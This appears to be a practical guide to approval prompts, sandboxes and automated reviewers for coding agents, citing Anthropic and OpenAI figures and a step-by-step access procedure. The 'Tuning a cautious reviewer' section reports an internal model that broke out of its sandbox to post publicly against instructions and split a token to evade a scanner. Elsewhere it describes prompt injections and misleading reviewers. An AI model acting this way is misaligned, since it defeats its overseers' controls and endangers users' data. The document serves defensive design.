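A better test is to plant requests that should be refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

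Human review would have added almost nothing to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the testers had checked everything the classifier let through, the share of commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so developers protecting their company's database may do better. But the testers also knew the vendor was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Fatigue would explain the fall from 17% to 5%, though the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and there seems to be no independent study of approval prompts in coding agents.

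Users who tire of prompts also switch them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let every command starting with `python` run outside the sandbox. Since a Python script can do almost anything its user can, that rule allows nearly everything. Strict prompting can therefore protect a team less than looser prompting that people leave on.

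Sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts because commands that stay inside the sandbox need no approval. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone, but the automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With three requests to review instead of 720, the user could read each one properly.

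### How automated reviewers decide

Auto-review, OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, is a separate agent that considers the planned action, the user's intent, the security policy and the likely damage. It reviews only actions that already need approval, such as a connection the sandbox has blocked. Turning it on doesn't open any access by itself, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer refuses actions that pose a critical risk, and allows a high-risk action only if the user has authorised it clearly enough and no rule forbids it. If the review crashes or times out, the action doesn't run.

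Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the filter flagged and clears false alarms. By default, only the repository the user is working in counts as trusted, so the classifier treats sending data anywhere else as a possible leak. It makes an exception for installing packages the project already declares.

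A reviewer can refuse a safe action or let a dangerous one through. Both companies have published rates for these errors.

| Reviewer | Safe actions refused | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, first stage only | 8.5% of ordinary actions | 6.6% of overeager actions; 1.8% of synthetic data leaks |
| Claude Code, both stages | 0.4% of ordinary actions | 17% of overeager actions; 5.7% of synthetic data leaks |
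| Codex Auto-review | 0.9% of requests that people had approved | 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions; 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

An overeager action is one in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic's 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The rates can't be used to rank the two products, because each company wrote its own tests. OpenAI's 0.9% may also overstate its reviewer's mistakes, because it counts disagreements with people who had approved the request, and some of those people may not have read it.

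In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. In one case, the user said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. The same mistake can happen with network requests. "Fix the checkout test" doesn't authorise an agent to upload the shop's configuration to a debugging service, even if the upload would help. A developer can make this error less likely by naming the hosts and actions she has in mind when she assigns the task.

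In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs tried the same prompt injections on both products. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer on. The Claude result is weak evidence about auto mode, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed. The Codex result is more informative, because 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with neither sandbox nor reviewer, so the two together stopped about two-thirds of them. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, which could change the figure.

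Both companies acknowledge that their reviewer can be wrong. In its own attack tests, OpenAI found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Anthropic recommended isolated environments for auto mode when it introduced the feature, and *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. An allowlist helps because it limits the hosts an agent can reach even when the reviewer is wrong.

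### Tuning a cautious reviewer

A reviewer that judges one action at a time can miss a harmful plan, because each step may look acceptable on its own. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. The model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then opened a public pull request on GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked a command that contained an access token, so the model split the token in two and put it back together while the program ran.

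OpenAI paused the model's internal use and built a monitor that follows the whole session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI calls the first version of these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and says it has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening them. It gives no figures for the interruptions or the protection.

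Anthropic's two stages illustrate such tuning. Suppose ten in 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would refuse about 850 safe actions, while both stages together would refuse about 40. But the share of dangerous actions missed would rise from 6.6% to 17%, or about one more of the ten. If each wrong refusal wastes a minute, adding the second stage saves about thirteen and a half hours for each additional dangerous action let through.

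That is a good trade if the worst likely miss is a deleted branch that someone can restore, but a bad one if it is a leaked customer database. The trade also depends on how often actions are dangerous. If only one in 10,000 is, the second stage saves about 135 hours per extra miss. A team that builds its own reviewer could use the cautious stage alone for connections from machines with customer data, and both stages everywhere else.

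Better information can reduce one kind of error without loosening the threshold. After Apollo Research found attacks that got past Anthropic's classifier, Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This makes OpenAI's claim plausible, but Anthropic didn't say whether the improved classifier refused more safe actions. A team that tunes its own controls should measure both missed attacks and refused safe actions before and after each change, because a reviewer that interrupts less often may also be missing more attacks.

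### One request, from block to expiry

The settings above cover parts of a request, and a team has to combine them into a procedure. Suppose the checkout agent gets an error when it tries to create a test charge.

The agent first has to find out what refused the connection. A 403 (forbidden) error often comes from the site itself. AWS says that when an allowed site returns one, the site's bot protection is typically the cause, and that a real block appears in the firewall's log. If the firewall blocked the connection, the agent reports the host and the command that needed it. It leaves the test unchanged instead of writing a stand-in that always passes.

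The developer then states the need and the alternatives she has tried:

> The checkout test has to create a test charge at test.payments.example. The mock server doesn't work because it still gives the old version's replies. The sandbox holds only a test key and invented orders. I need access until Friday.

If the agent drafts this request, the approver has to check it against the task. Trębacz and colleagues keep the reviewer separate from the agent because an agent trained to complete its task is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier reads, so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. When Anthropic included those messages and the output of the agent's tools, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions.

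For example, the agent might write that it needs to send an error log to helpdesk-logs.example so that the library's maintainers can reproduce the fault. The repair doesn't require this, even though the reason sounds sensible. If the developer searches the run's log for the hostname, she may find that it first appeared in a readme file the agent had downloaded. Anthropic's classifier can't trace a hostname this way because it doesn't receive the tools' output. It can still block the upload because the user never asked for it.

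The payment request passes this check because the test can't run without the charge. The agent asked for access to every host under payments.example, but the approver allows only the test service, and only for creating charges with the test key. He records the reason beside the rule so that anyone who finds it later can judge whether the reason still holds. OpenAI's rules for its own staff also carry a written justification, for example, that a rule allows read-only inspection of pull requests.

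The grant also needs to expire. When Superconductor, a platform for coding agents, blocks a domain, its *Network sandboxing* lets the user keep blocking it, allow it for the whole project, or allow it only for the current ticket (the record of one piece of work). The ticket option suits the payment request because nobody has to remember to remove the rule. In a product without this option, the team can schedule a job to delete the rule on Friday.

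On Friday, someone compares the grant with the proxy's log. If the agent never used the connection, the stated need was probably wrong, and the next such request deserves closer scrutiny. If several developers have asked for the same test service that month, the administrator can add it to the standing list, with the same limits, so that it no longer triggers prompts. OpenAI uses its logs similarly, to see how often the network sandbox blocks or prompts and which settings need tuning.

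### Urgent exceptions

The team can authorise the on-call engineer in advance to give an agent access to one named host for one hour when the usual approver is unavailable, with logging on and an automatic message to the security team. For example, if the shop's checkout fails at two in the morning, the engineer can let the agent use a diagnostic service that isn't on the approved list. The written justification can wait until the next working day, when someone else reads the log and confirms that the access has ended.

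Letting Claude Code retry a blocked command outside its sandbox is the fastest way around the block, but it may grant more access than the engineer needs. If she needs only one more host, she can add it or run the command herself. Anthropic expects a person to take over in some cases anyway. The auto mode classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic also recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

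An emergency route has to work when other systems are failing. A rule change in AWS's firewall takes a few minutes to spread, so the engineer should allow for that delay before concluding that it failed. Codex refuses an action when its automated reviewer times out, so an outage that also affects the reviewer would block every request that needs approval. The team should therefore rehearse an urgent request with the reviewer switched off to check that a person can still answer it.

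Teams also need to count emergency approvals. If an engineer can get access to a host in one minute by declaring an emergency, but has to wait two days after filling in a form, they will soon declare emergencies often. If most of these turn out to be routine requests, the team can fix the cause by answering the form faster.
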